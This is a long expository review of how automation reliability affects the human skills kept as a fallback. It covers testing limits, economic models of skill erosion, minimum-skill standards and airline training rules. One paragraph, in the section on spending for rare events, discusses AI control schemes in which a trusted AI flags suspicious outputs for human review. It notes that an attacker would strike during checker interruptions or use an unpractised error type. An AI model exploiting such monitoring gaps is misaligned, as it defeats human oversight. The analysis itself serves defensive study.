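Self-driving cars are the familiar example. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that a car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal failure to demonstrate that it matched the US death rate at the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles (*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*). Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety* that some demonstrations would take hundreds of billions of miles, and that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. Proving that the cars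 are safer than human drivers by a given margin takes longer than proving that they are as safe. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists estimates of 5 to 30 billion miles for various margins, but criticises them all for using a statistical distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few.

In the airline example, the break-even rate is about 2.7 failures per million flights. The country could show that its automation was below that rate after about 1.1 million flights without a failure, which would take just over a year. An airline with 10,000 flights a year would need more than a century. If the true rate were 2 failures a year nationwide, the country would need roughly 16 years of records for a 50 per cent chance of showing that the rate was below break-even. Engineers would probably have replaced the software by then, and the old records might be little help in estimating the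 new version's failure rate.

Testing can't feasibly establish much lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for about 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would still need 114 years. Models that extrapolate from bugs already fixed don't solve the problem. For one program, such a model predicted that reaching the required level would mean removing 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of testing to appear.

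Without enough data, people have to rely on judgement, which is poor for probabilities this small. Sheridan and Nadler note that people tend to treat probabilities of one in 100,000 and one in 100 million as the same. Those differ by a factor of 1,000, and in the airline example a factor of 100 was enough to turn a large gain into a large loss.

Littlewood argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that science can justify only relatively modest claims of reliability. Ashmore (2014) is more optimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure it in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Butler and Finelli's own calculations leave some room for this. If a system receives only one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, demonstrating the one-in-a-billion standard would take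 about 1.3 years.

An engineered fallback may also be easier to assess than the automation it backs up. About 300 successful trials in a row are enough to show that it works at least 99 per cent of the time when called on, provided the trials resemble real failures. Showing that it fails independently of the automation is much harder. Butler and Finelli describe programs that each fail about once in 10,000 hours and fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would underestimate the joint rate by a factor of more than 300.

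### Success rates from simulators

Real takeovers are too rare to yield a reliable value for *g*, so researchers measure it in simulators. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* points out that in driving studies, researchers have to repeat the same failures to get a reliable average, but participants may become practised at handling those failures.

Repetition probably inflates both groups' success rates, but its effect on the difference between them is less clear. Unpractised people might relearn the skill during the test and catch up, making practice look less useful than it is. Alternatively, the practised group might have rehearsed the same few failures that appear in the test, so practice would look more useful than it would be against an unexpected failure.

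Even an ideal experiment would leave the break-even point very uncertain. Suppose researchers test 100 practised and 100 unpractised pilots once each, without warning, and find success rates of 95 and 80 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 24 percentage points. With the other costs unchanged, the break-even point could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 7 failures a year.

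When nobody can run an experiment, analysts may use error rates from a model of human reliability. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* assigns a 24 per cent chance of human error to one emergency protocol and about 1 to 3 per cent to two others. These figures help identify which task is most likely to go wrong. They are much weaker evidence that a training programme will raise the success rate by 15 percentage points, because nobody has observed people perform the procedure before and after the training.

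### Extreme losses

The loss from a failed takeover may vary more than any other input. Suppose 99 out of 100 losses are $1 billion each and the hundredth is $200 billion, perhaps because the aircraft hits a chemical plant. The average loss is then about $3 billion, three times the usual loss, so the break-even point falls from 2.7 failures a year to about 0.9. With 10 failures a year and unpractised pilots, the extreme loss would occur about once in 50 years, so 22 years of records would probably not include one.

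Higher stakes strengthen the case for practice only if practised people prevent more disasters than they cause. Defenders of a skill reserve can argue that the ordinary record understates its value. If each loss cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion, practice would seem to pay even at 0.1 failures a year, since it would prevent losses averaging $1.5 billion a year. But a mistaken takeover might cause the same kind of disaster. In the example, unneeded interventions destroy an aircraft once every five years, which would cost an average of $20 billion a year at $100 billion each. Practised people would prevent more disasters than they cause only if there were at least 1.3 failures a year, regardless of the size of each loss.

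The argument for keeping people proficient in case of a catastrophe is strongest where their intervention can do little harm by itself. A navigator can take star sights without changing course, but a pilot who takes the controls changes the flight and can put it at risk.

### What expected value leaves out

A certain loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $1 billion have the same expected value. But a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $1 billion has good reason to prefer the certain loss, which is why people buy insurance. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One such rule would be to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, although a planner who uses it also has to consider the worst that could happen if a person took over by mistake.

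The average also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. An average of ten failures a year could mean roughly one a month, or a hundred on a single day once every ten years. Airlines might cope with monthly failures but be overwhelmed by a hundred at once.

A single total also doesn't show how costs and risks are distributed. An airline bears the cost of practice, while passengers and people on the ground bear much of the risk, so practice may be worthwhile for society but not for the airline. A regulator can respond by requiring a minimum level of skill. Inagaki adds that allocating work purely by cost can leave operators unsure what they are responsible for and doesn't guarantee them a satisfying job.

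The yearly formula also leaves out how hard some decisions are to reverse. Suppose the airlines can't tell whether failures will occur 10 times a year or 0.1 times, and will learn the answer in a year. Continuing to practise wastes $385 million if failures are rare, while stopping forgoes $1.1 billion if they are common. On those figures, practice is worth keeping for the year if the chance of frequent failures is above about 26 per cent. But if rebuilding the skill would take another three years, stopping by mistake costs $4.4 billion, and a chance of about 8 per cent is enough. Employers should therefore want stronger evidence that the automation is reliable before giving up skills that take longer to rebuild.

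## Why better automation gives firms less reason to preserve skill

An employer deciding whether to pay for practice counts its own gains and losses. But the decision also affects workers, who carry their skills, or lack of them, into their next job, and younger colleagues, who need someone to learn from. An employer can therefore calculate correctly and still keep less skill than workers or the public would want. In 2026, researchers published several mathematical models of when this happens.

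### What an employer gains from a human fallback

The model in *Managing the Human Fallback* follows an employer and a worker over two periods. The worker's skill, *s*, is the share of a standard workload that they complete correctly alone. The AI's capability, α, is the share it completes when it works, and α is higher than *s*. The AI fails with probability π, and the worker then does the job unaided. The employer chooses *h*, the share of the work that passes through the worker, who might review the AI's output or do part of the task by hand. Output is

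- α − δ*h*(α − *s*) when the AI works
- *s* when the AI fails

where δ measures how strongly the worker's involvement changes the result. Involving a worker who is weaker than the AI lowers output whenever the AI works. With α = 0.5, *s* = 0.3 and δ = 0.05, full involvement lowers it from 0.50 to 0.49. The employer accepts this loss only if involvement now makes the worker more useful later.

It can, because skill changes from one period to the next:

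next skill = *s* + [φ*h*π(1 − π) − γ(1 − *h*)(1 − π)] × (α − *s*)

The φ term is learning. It is largest when the AI fails about half the time, on the assumption that people need both good AI output to learn from and failures to practise on. The γ term is erosion, which happens when the AI works and the person isn't involved. Skill holds steady when the two terms are equal, so that φ*h*π = γ(1 − *h*), which gives

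*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

The table uses illustrative values from the paper, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3.

| How often the AI fails | Involvement needed to hold skill steady | Share of the gap to the AI that a fully involved worker closes per period |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 57% | 12% |
| 35% | 63% | 11% |
| 10% | 86% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.5% |

With an AI that fails 1 per cent of the time, the worker has to stay involved in nearly everything just to avoid getting worse. The formula expresses Bainbridge's irony, but it assumes that people learn from failures. If they learned equally well from working alongside a functioning AI, the same values would require 38 per cent involvement at every failure rate. A simulator that stages failures could also provide practice that doesn't depend on real ones, but the formula does not account for this.

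### Which workers the employer keeps involved

In the second period the employer has no later period to prepare for, so it leaves the work to the AI and uses the worker only when the AI fails. Skill built in the first period therefore earns money only during those failures. The employer weighs that gain against the output it loses now and the higher wage it must pay later, since the model assumes that the labour market pays more for skill. It then chooses a target level of skill and involves each worker just enough to reach it.

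The employer involves the least skilled workers most, because it wants people who can cope with a failure and experts would cost it more. With the paper's illustrative values (α = 0.5, failures 45 per cent of the time now and 35 per cent later), the target skill level is about 0.25. The employer fully involves workers whose skill is below about 0.22 and lets the skill of everyone above about 0.29 fade.

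This pattern depends on the assumption that each additional unit of skill raises wages by more than the last, so extra skill raises weaker workers' wages less. The paper also gives a second reason, that weaker workers have more to learn and so involvement teaches them more. This effect cancels out in the equations because involving weaker workers also reduces output more, in exactly the same proportion.

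Better future reliability directly weakens the employer's motive to preserve skill. If the employer expects the AI to fail 30 per cent of the time instead of 35, the target skill falls from about 0.25 to 0.08, and it reaches zero at a failure rate of about 10 per cent. Expecting a much more capable AI that fails just as often doesn't change the motive, because the worker's skill affects second-period output only when the AI fails, and output then doesn't depend on the AI's capability. Neither result requires learning to peak at a particular failure rate, so both are more robust than the percentages in the table.

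These results assume that the employer controls how involved people are. If workers choose their own effort, the AI's capability can matter. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) shows that making an AI more capable without making it more reliable can lower expected output, because people put in less effort and are then worse off when it fails. The paper also describes a result by Bastani and Cachon, in which an employer may prefer a less reliable AI because a more reliable one makes it too expensive to motivate people to watch for errors.

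The equations in *Managing the Human Fallback* also imply that what is best for the employer differs from what is best for the employer and worker combined. A higher wage is a cost to the employer but income to the worker, so it cancels out in the combined total. In the illustrative example, the two together would do best if every worker below the AI's level stayed fully involved, as long as the future failure rate exceeded about 10 per cent. At 35 per cent, the employer acting alone gives up on everyone with a skill above 0.29. The gap would be wider in an aircraft or a chemical plant, because the model counts a failed task only as lost revenue and leaves out injuries to other people.

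### When workers can change employers

Competition for staff can give employers another reason to build skill. In the second part of the model, two identical employers pay the same market wage, and workers prefer the job that will leave them more skilled. An employer may then keep people involved just to attract workers, even in the last period, when it has no use for their skill as a fallback.

This motive favours the most skilled of the workers who are still below the AI's level. Involving them reduces output only slightly because they are nearly as good as the AI, and extra skill raises their future wages most. Mobility can therefore reverse the earlier pattern, with practice going to the best workers instead of the weakest. That helps maintain a skill reserve only if other employers pay for the skills workers need to take over from the AI. Many employers may value a programmer's ability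 to debug without AI, but there may be no other employer who values an operator's knowledge of one plant's quirks.

The AI's capability also matters when workers can change employers. A more capable AI widens the gap from which workers learn, so employers involve them more. Greater reliability can then raise or lower involvement, which in one example is highest when the AI fails about half the time.

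However, if workers care little about what a job teaches them, mobility leads employers to invest less in skill than they would if staff couldn't leave, because staff can take the skill elsewhere. The economist Gary Becker made this argument about general training in 1962. Identical employers can even split into one that trains workers and another that recruits them once trained. In the paper's example, the recruiter earns more per worker (7.73 against 7.47). That example assumes an AI that at first fails 72 per cent of the time, so it shows only that such a split is possible.

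### The augmentation trap

An employer may also let workers lose too much skill because the person deciding will have left the role before the damage appears. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a worker who hands a share of the work to an AI. Output rises at once, while skill gradually falls towards a level that depends on how much the worker still practises. The AI in their model never fails, but skill still matters because it improves the worker's output with or without the AI.

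A simple case of their equations illustrates the trap. Suppose unaided output at full skill is 1, and output with AI is skill + 0.6*u* − 0.15*u*², where *u* is the amount of work handed to AI. Skill moves towards 1 − *u* at a rate of 0.3 a year. Handing over a little more work immediately adds 0.6 − 0.3*u* to output per unit of *u*. The resulting loss of future skill counts for 0.3/(0.3 + *r*) per unit, where *r* is the rate at which the decision-maker discounts the future.

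A manager who expects to stay three years has an *r* of about 0.33, so the cost is 0.48 and the manager hands over 41 per cent of the work. A worker planning a ten-year career has an *r* of 0.10. The cost is then 0.75, more than the gain from even the first bit of AI use, and the worker would hand over nothing. Under the manager's choice, with output before AI set at 100:

| Time after adoption | Unaided skill | Output with AI |
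|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 122 |
| 1 year | 89 | 112 |
| 3 years | 76 | 98 |
| 10 years | 61 | 83 |
| Long run | 59 | 81 |

Output stays above its old level for about two and a half years, which is most of the manager's tenure. Discounted at the worker's rate, total output is about 9 per cent lower than it would have been without AI. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for cases like this, in which AI leaves the worker worse off over time than if nobody had adopted it.

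Someone who knows their skill will fade may still reasonably take the early gains, so a fall in long-run output is not enough to make a trap. In the model, workers who choose their own AI use never fall into the trap, because they could always choose none. Workers fall into it only when someone else decides for them, either with a shorter horizon or without counting what the skill is worth to them outside the job. Caosun and Aral compare a software engineer in a city with many employers, who has good reason to resist losing coding skill, with one in a company town, who has much less reason to.

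Caosun and Aral's model also predicts a permanent split in skill when the AI depends little on its user's expertise. Less skilled workers gain most from such a tool, so they use it most, lose skill and then rely on it even more. Experienced workers use it little and keep improving. In the fallback model, by contrast, the weakest workers get the most practice because their employer needs them to cope when the automation fails. Caosun and Aral's model does not include such failures.

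### Costs that fall on later generations

Automation can keep workers from developing a skill as well as cause them to lose one. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts direct AI well because they spent years building their judgement, and that AI now lets their successors skip those years. Catrinescu (2026) formalises this concern in *The Capability Transfer* by extending Caosun and Aral's single-worker model to a firm with junior and senior staff.

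In this model, juniors become seniors by practising unaided on tasks that the AI can't yet do well. As vendors improve the AI, fewer such tasks remain, so the firm produces fewer seniors. It also needs fewer, which hides the problem at first. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032, then 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 9 per cent by 2050. The effort its seniors can put into work the AI can't do falls much sooner, by 41 per cent in 2035 and 79 per cent in 2050.

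A short-sighted manager would give little weight to a loss nine years away. At the discount rate of Caosun and Aral's three-year manager, the loss counts for about 5 per cent of its size, compared with about 41 per cent at the ten-year worker's rate. Catrinescu also estimates that workers paid 93 per cent of the cost of building the expertise that the AI replaces, while the firm collects the savings straight away. She is describing who paid, and does not claim that this makes the economy less efficient.

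The firm can avoid most of the shortage by giving juniors some of the difficult work to do unaided, even though they do it worse. In the model, this brings the number of seniors to within 2 per cent of what the firm needs. Some employers may already be trying to prevent such a shortage. Catrinescu cites IBM's plan to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, partly to secure future senior staff. But a firm that trains juniors risks losing them to rivals, and if every firm expects to hire its experts elsewhere, the shortage spreads to all of them. Gan and Gan model a related shortage of people able to check automated work.

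Catrinescu's model is tied more closely to data than the others, though not on the point that matters most here. She based its productivity gains on experiments from 2023 to 2025, and the model reproduced the direction of a gap in US payroll records. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 19 per cent behind that in less exposed ones. This is evidence about hiring, not about whether fewer juniors are becoming experts. Other causes may also have contributed to the gap. The European Central Bank, for example, attributes weak youth employment in the euro area to a cooling economy. Nobody has measured how quickly AI absorbs senior workers' judgement, and Catrinescu calls this the model's least certain number. Her figures for 2050 are therefore best read as a scenario.

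### Why people may not go back

People might not return to working without AI even if it later became expensive or less useful. Lambiotte (2026) explains why in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*. In his model, people work either alone, for a payoff equal to their skill level (from 0 to 1), or with AI, for a fixed payoff *b*. Occasionally they compare themselves with a colleague and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

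A population of experts takes up AI only if *b* is above 1, however quickly skills erode. Going back is harder because, when everyone relies on AI, someone who stops using it earns almost nothing at first. Few colleagues follow, and the person may give up before the skill returns. With Lambiotte's standard settings, the population returns to unaided work only if *b* falls below 0.32. When *b* is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts and a population dependent on AI both stay as they are, although they face the same AI.

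A temporary advantage can therefore have a lasting effect. Lambiotte simulated 10,000 people, a few of whom switched at random, and temporarily raised *b* from 0.6 to 1.2. When the increase lasted 15 time units, the population went back to working unaided in every run, but when it lasted 17, the population stayed with AI in every run. If people reconsider their use of AI about once a week, four months of low prices would be enough to keep them using it after prices rose again.

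Doubling the speed of relearning raises the return threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, so people go back sooner. Faster skill erosion doesn't change that threshold, but it shortens the temporary advantage needed to lock people in. If Lambiotte is right, refresher training would do more to keep a return possible than slowing the loss of skill would. In one set of simulations, skill held by people working without AI did about three times as much to bring the population back as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was still fading.

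Lock-in is not inevitable even in these models. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), which Lambiotte builds on, includes the possibility that AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. If that effect outweighs the erosion of skill, the population settles on a mixture of AI users and non-users instead of locking in. An airline or a power company can also order a return to manual work and pay for the retraining, rather than wait for employees to imitate each other. Lambiotte's result fits better where individuals choose their own tools, as many programmers and writers do.

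Lambiotte assumes that people relearn a lost skill no faster than beginners learn it. The typing studies suggest that former experts relearn much faster, which would make it easier for them to return.

### How measured learning rates could change the results

None of these papers tracks real workers' unaided skill over time. Lambiotte says he did not calibrate his model against data, and *Managing the Human Fallback* explains how an employer could measure each quantity but does not estimate any of them. The employer would record how often the AI hands work back to people, give staff occasional tasks without AI, and see how their scores change with the amount of work they do themselves.

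Real learning rates could change the conclusions substantially. The worked example of the augmentation trap uses Caosun and Aral's illustrative rate, at which a person who stops using AI recovers half the lost skill in 2.3 years, and skill fades equally slowly. In the 2025 meta-analysis of movement skills, people who stopped practising took only about six and a half months to lose half the accuracy they had gained. If skill faded and recovered that fast, more of the loss would occur while the three-year manager was still there. The manager's future loss would rise from 0.48 to about 0.80, more than the immediate gain of 0.6, so the manager would not hand over any work. The trap is therefore more of a danger for expertise that takes years to build and fades slowly, but there is little evidence on losses over such long periods.

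Caosun and Aral also assume that using AI always reduces skill on balance. The calculator studies cited by Margondai and colleagues are counterexamples, and so are the programmers who learned more when they asked an AI for explanations. When a tool teaches its users, using it may serve both the employer's short-term interest and the worker's long-term interest.

Caosun and Aral propose two experiments. To test their central claim, a company would randomly vary how much its staff use AI, or how they use it, and measure their unaided performance at the start and every six months. To test the effect of short horizons, it would randomly choose some managers to reward for short-term results and others for results over several years. If they are right, staff under the short-term managers would use AI more and lose more skill, but only in jobs where the tool's early gains hide a later loss. Unplanned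 AI outages could provide a cheaper, rougher test, because researchers could compare how people who rely on AI perform without it with how their colleagues who don't rely on it perform.

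## Requiring a minimum level of human skill

Even an employer that paid for every loss its decisions caused might let its people's skills fade, because practice may cost more than it saves when the automation rarely fails. The alternative is to require that people be able to do the task to a stated minimum standard whenever the automation fails. The standard is the same whether failures happen every month or once in 50 years.

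Gan and Gan compare the two approaches for work that people check with the help of an automated tool, such as changes to important software. They ask how many errors the reviewers would catch if the tool stopped working. They simulated their figures using illustrative settings instead of data from a real organisation, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers.

### How a better checker reduces the value of skill

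The simulation measures detection with *d′* ("d-prime"), a standard index from signal detection theory. It rises when people catch more errors without wrongly flagging more correct work. Its square is a sum of three kinds of evidence:

*d′*² = baseline + human skill + automated checker

The baseline, 0.25, is what people would notice without special training. Of the three checkers in the simulation, the weakest contributes 2.25 units and the best contributes 16. A checker contributes nothing when it is down. Reviewers wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct work throughout.

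Training reviewers helps less when a good checker already gives them plenty of evidence. On these settings, raising their skill from 2 units to 3 would increase the share of errors they catch from 44 to 56 per cent without a checker, from 68 to 76 per cent with the weakest checker, and from 99.6 to 99.7 per cent with the best. Training still helps when the checker is down, but that is only 20 per cent of the time, so an organisation that buys the best checker has much less reason to pay for skill.

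The table shows what happens when each organisation minimises its total expected cost and the checker fails after a long spell of working normally.

| Automated checker (simulated) | Human skill kept, in units | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught at the start of an interruption | Errors caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
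| Best | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

People with no training for the task would catch about 13 per cent, so reviewers who have worked with the best checker are only slightly better than novices when an interruption begins. They then improve quickly because the organisation starts retraining them immediately.

These organisations bear the full harm from every missed error. Over the long run, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors, compared with 15.0 per cent for the one with the weakest. But during interruptions it misses 41.3 per cent, compared with 23.0 per cent. Someone who cares only about the total would accept that trade-off.

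In Gan and Gan's model, skill also helps while the checker is working, which it doesn't in *Managing the Human Fallback*. A better checker therefore replaces some of skill's everyday value, even if it fails as often as a worse one.

This result doesn't hold for every tool, since some make expert interpretation more valuable. Even within the model, skill and a weak checker can reinforce each other if the share of correct work that reviewers may flag is capped below about 2.3 per cent. Nobody has yet shown the mechanism operating in a real organisation. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and periodically testing the teams without it.

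### Training that arrives too late

An organisation might plan to retrain people once the automation fails. But skill continues to fade until the training takes effect. Suppose the work requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10 per cent of their skill each period, and new training first helps four periods after an interruption begins. A team that starts at exactly 1 has 0.90 after one period, 0.81 after two and 0.729 after three. To still have 1 at that point, it must start with

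1/0.9³ = 1.372

or 37 per cent more than the task requires. If training took twelve periods to help, the team would have to start with about 3.2, so shortening the training may be cheaper than holding so much spare skill. Former experts who relearn quickly need a smaller margin, and so does a team that gets useful practice from the interruption itself. Trainees already on their way also count. If they add 0.1 in each period, they replace what the team loses, and a starting level of 1 is enough.

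The starting level a team needs also depends on how long the interruption lasts. With the same 10 per cent loss and four-period delay, the team needs a level of 1 for an interruption of one period, 1.11 for two periods, 1.23 for three and the full 1.372 for four or more, since new training can make up the loss after that. A team that faces frequent short interruptions can therefore keep a smaller reserve, but it has to keep replenishing it because another interruption may come soon.

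Average availability doesn't show how long interruptions last. A checker that is down 20 per cent of the time could fail at random in one period out of five, so that interruptions last 1.25 periods on average. It could also run for about 33 periods at a time and then stay down for about eight, as in the main simulation. For an organisation minimising expected cost, with the middle checker and random interruptions, Gan and Gan put the value of a first unit of skill at 2.46, whether or not the checker is working. With long interruptions, the value falls to 1.98 while the checker works and rises to 4.38 once it has failed. Long interruptions therefore give the organisation less reason to prepare in advance, even though a guaranteed minimum requires more preparation for them.

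### The cost of a minimum

In the simulation, Gan and Gan require each organisation to be able to catch at least 50 per cent of errors whenever its checker fails. With the weakest and middle checkers, this requirement adds nothing to the cost, because the organisation would keep enough skill anyway. With the best checker, it adds about 15 per cent, because the better checker removes much of the everyday benefit that would otherwise have justified keeping the skill.

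The better checker still lowers total cost when the organisation has to meet the minimum. Starting from the same level of skill, the total cost per period, in the model's units, is 1.203 with the middle checker and 0.701 with the best one. Meeting the minimum raises the second figure to 0.807, so the organisation keeps most of the savings.

Stricter minimums require far more skill. Catching 90 per cent of errors without a checker takes 8.31 units of skill, compared with 2.46 for catching half. An organisation that bears only part of the harm is also further from meeting any minimum voluntarily. If it bears 30 per cent, it keeps 0.57 units with the middle checker instead of 2.46 and catches 23 per cent of errors when an interruption starts. A regulator would probably have to impose the minimum on such an organisation and check that its people meet it.

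Reviewers can also catch more errors by becoming more suspicious. In the simulation, reviewers used to the best checker catch 21.5 per cent of errors during an interruption if they are allowed to wrongly flag 5 per cent of correct work. If they are allowed to wrongly flag 20 per cent, they catch 50.6 per cent of errors, which meets the 50 per cent minimum without any extra skill.

The drawback is more false alarms. If the team reviewed 1,000 software changes, 10 of which contained an error, it would catch about three more errors but wrongly flag about 150 more correct changes. That may be acceptable for a few days if flagged changes only wait for a second look, but much less so if each false alarm leads to an unneeded intervention. If all the work can safely wait, the organisation can stop until the checker is back and may not need a skill reserve.

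### Testing people with planted errors

An organisation has to test its people without the automation to know whether they meet the minimum skill level. Real errors may be too rare to test people with, so Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in work that someone has already verified. The test should also include correct work, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

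Suppose reviewers catch 50 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the correct items. To calculate *d′*, the organisation converts both shares into positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other, which gives 1.645. Squaring this gives 2.71. Subtracting the baseline of 0.25, measured by testing people without the specialist training, leaves 2.46 units of skill. The organisation can compare this with the 8.31 units reviewers would need to catch 90 per cent of the errors.

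A test with 100 errors and 100 correct items gives a standard error of about 0.8 on the estimate of 2.71. That is precise enough to show that the reviewers are far from the 90 per cent standard, but not to detect the roughly 0.37 units of skill they would lose in one period without practice. Measuring how fast skill fades therefore requires longer periods without practice or more people.

The same cases can test the checker. If it does worse than before on new cases from current work, its accuracy has fallen, even if no one has reported a failure. If it does well alone but adds little when people use it, they may be deferring to it or relying on the same evidence. Existing rules for people mostly specify an amount of practice, such as a number of shifts for US reactor operators or three takeoffs and landings every 90 days for airline pilots. Gan and Gan would instead require however much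 practice is needed to sustain a given level of detection.

Airports already test people with planted errors on a large scale. Their X-ray machines insert pictures of guns, knives and bombs into images of passengers' bags and record whether the screener notices. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1,199,838 such images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted threats were also more likely to find real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle through, so the scores were a useful measure of skill.

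About 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison, in which 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. Reaching 90 per cent, a safer level for deciding that a particular person needs retraining, required between 357 and 728 images in six months, but the average screener saw 345. By the end, the planted threats had also become too easy for many screeners, which made it harder to distinguish the good from the very good.

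Buser and colleagues warn that a score of 90 per cent does not prove that someone would find 90 per cent of real threats. Screeners found a larger share of the inserted threat images than of the smuggled items, perhaps because some of the images look artificial. The researchers also had no usable record of false alarms, so they could not calculate *d′*.

Tests with planted errors can also overstate people's skill if the errors are too common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which people missed four times as many targets when targets appeared in 1 per cent of trials instead of 50 per cent. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. A test in which half the items contain errors could therefore greatly overstate how well reviewers do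 at ordinary work. Making the errors rarer is more realistic but takes longer. At the airport's rate of 2.9 per cent, someone has to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 planted threats.

### Spending on events that hardly ever happen

A fixed minimum can waste money, because it demands the same skill however unlikely the failure is. Many electric utilities set a similar minimum for spare generating capacity, which they need when demand is unusually high or power stations break down. For decades, they have aimed to run short only one day in ten years. Carden, Wintermantel and Pfeifenberger (2011), in *The Economics of Resource Adequacy Planning*, found no justification for that target in the literature they surveyed, except that customers were used to it.

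Planners don't agree on what the reliability standard means. In a case study by Carden and colleagues, a utility that allowed one shortage in ten years needed 14.5 per cent spare capacity, while one that allowed 24 hours of shortages over the same period needed 10 per cent. The stricter version reduced the average customer's time without power by about six minutes a year, while faults in local networks caused about 150 minutes. But spare capacity also reduces expensive emergency purchases, and Carden and colleagues conclude that a fixed standard can be too low as well as too high.

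The waste may be small even when the minimum is too high. In *Brattle Economists Analyze Economically-Optimal Planning Reserve Margin for Texas Power Market*, Newell, Pfeifenberger and colleagues estimated that spare generating capacity of 9 to 11 per cent would minimise expected costs in Texas, while the one-day-in-ten-years reliability standard required 13 to 15 per cent. Meeting the standard would raise customers' bills by only about 1 per cent and make costs less volatile.

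Planners could make that comparison because they had records of weather, demand and breakdowns. An organisation with new automation may lack such records, and its failures may be too rare to measure. Gan and Gan argue that a minimum skill level has an advantage here because people can check whether they meet it without knowing how often interruptions occur or how long they last. A minimum also works if the event that disables the checker introduces extra errors, as a botched software update might. An organisation that had assumed a constant error rate would have kept too little skill in that case.

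Averages are even less useful if an adversary chooses when to attack. Some proposed safeguards against harmful behaviour by AI systems use a weaker, trusted AI to select suspicious outputs for people to inspect. In the simulation, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8 per cent of errors on average but 78.5 per cent when an interruption starts after a long working spell, which is when an attacker would strike. Catching 99 per cent of attempts at that moment would take 15.5 units of skill, over six times what the organisation with the middle checker has. Pausing the work or adding a second automated check would probably be more practical. The simulation covers only ordinary errors of a known kind, and an attacker could choose a kind that nobody had practised finding.

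Economists have debated a similar rule in conservation. Bishop (1978), in *Endangered Species and Uncertainty*, developed the "safe minimum standard", under which society avoids extinctions unless the cost is unacceptably large. The usual justification was that preservation limits the worst possible loss. Ready and Bishop later weakened that justification in *Endangered species and the safe minimum standard*, showing that an equally plausible way of setting up the problem favours allowing extinction.

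A requirement for a minimum level of human skill can't rest on caution alone. Suppose practice costs $1 million and a disaster costs $100 million. If practised people would certainly prevent the disaster, the worst outcome is a loss of $1 million with practice and $100 million without it. If they might fail, the worst outcome with practice is a loss of $101 million, so a planner who looks only at worst outcomes would give up the practice. Defenders of a minimum therefore need evidence that practised people would succeed.

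They also need some idea of how often failures happen, though a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose a minimum skill requirement costs $2 million a year and would avoid a $50 million loss in each interruption. By the break-even formula, it pays for itself if interruptions come more often than once every 25 years. A manager may not know whether to expect one every 5 years or every 15, but the spending is justified either way. If the requirement paid for itself only with monthly interruptions, ten years without one would be strong evidence against it.

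## Which flying skills airlines and regulators try to preserve

Airline pilots must regularly show in a simulator that they can fly by hand through a set of emergencies, however rarely those emergencies happen. For most other hand flying, regulators only give advice, and each airline decides how much its pilots do. Airlines have also let two professions disappear once machines could do the work.

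### The navigator and the flight engineer

Until the 1960s, long-haul crews often included a navigator, who fixed the aircraft's position over the ocean with a sextant and radio signals. Inertial navigation systems, which calculate position from the aircraft's own movements, took over that job from around 1970. The flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel, electrics and hydraulics from a separate panel, lasted longer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that safety did not require a third crew member in the jets then in development. Earlier Boeing 747s carried a flight engineer, but the 747-400, which entered service in 1989, had only two pilots.

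The jobs of navigator and flight engineer ended because designers had built backups as well as automation. A long-haul jet typically carries three inertial units, so one can fail without leaving the crew lost. If a pump or generator fails, a cockpit display identifies the fault and often shows the checklist. The pilots took on what remained of both jobs, mainly checking the navigation computer and working through faults. In Casner's simulator experiment, pilots did worst at these two tasks.

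Hand flying is harder to replace because the fault that stops the autopilot may also disable its backup. An autopilot relies on speed readings, so if ice blocks all the speed sensors at once, a second autopilot that uses the same sensors will fail too. This is a *common-cause failure*, in which one event disables several safeguards. A pilot can still hold a safe nose angle and engine power without knowing the speed, provided they remember to do it.

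### What airlines must do and what regulators advise

The best-known binding requirement is a *recent-practice rule*, under which people must have done a task a minimum number of times within a set recent period. US airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days, and European law has a similar rule. Simulator sessions count. The rule doesn't specify how much of each flight a pilot must fly by hand, so a few minutes at the controls can satisfy it.

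Other binding rules cover training. The FAA's 2013 rule, whose costs and benefits the agency estimated from past accidents, added several exercises that pilots must fly by hand:

- slow flight, just above stalling speed
- flight with unreliable airspeed readings
- instrument departures and arrivals
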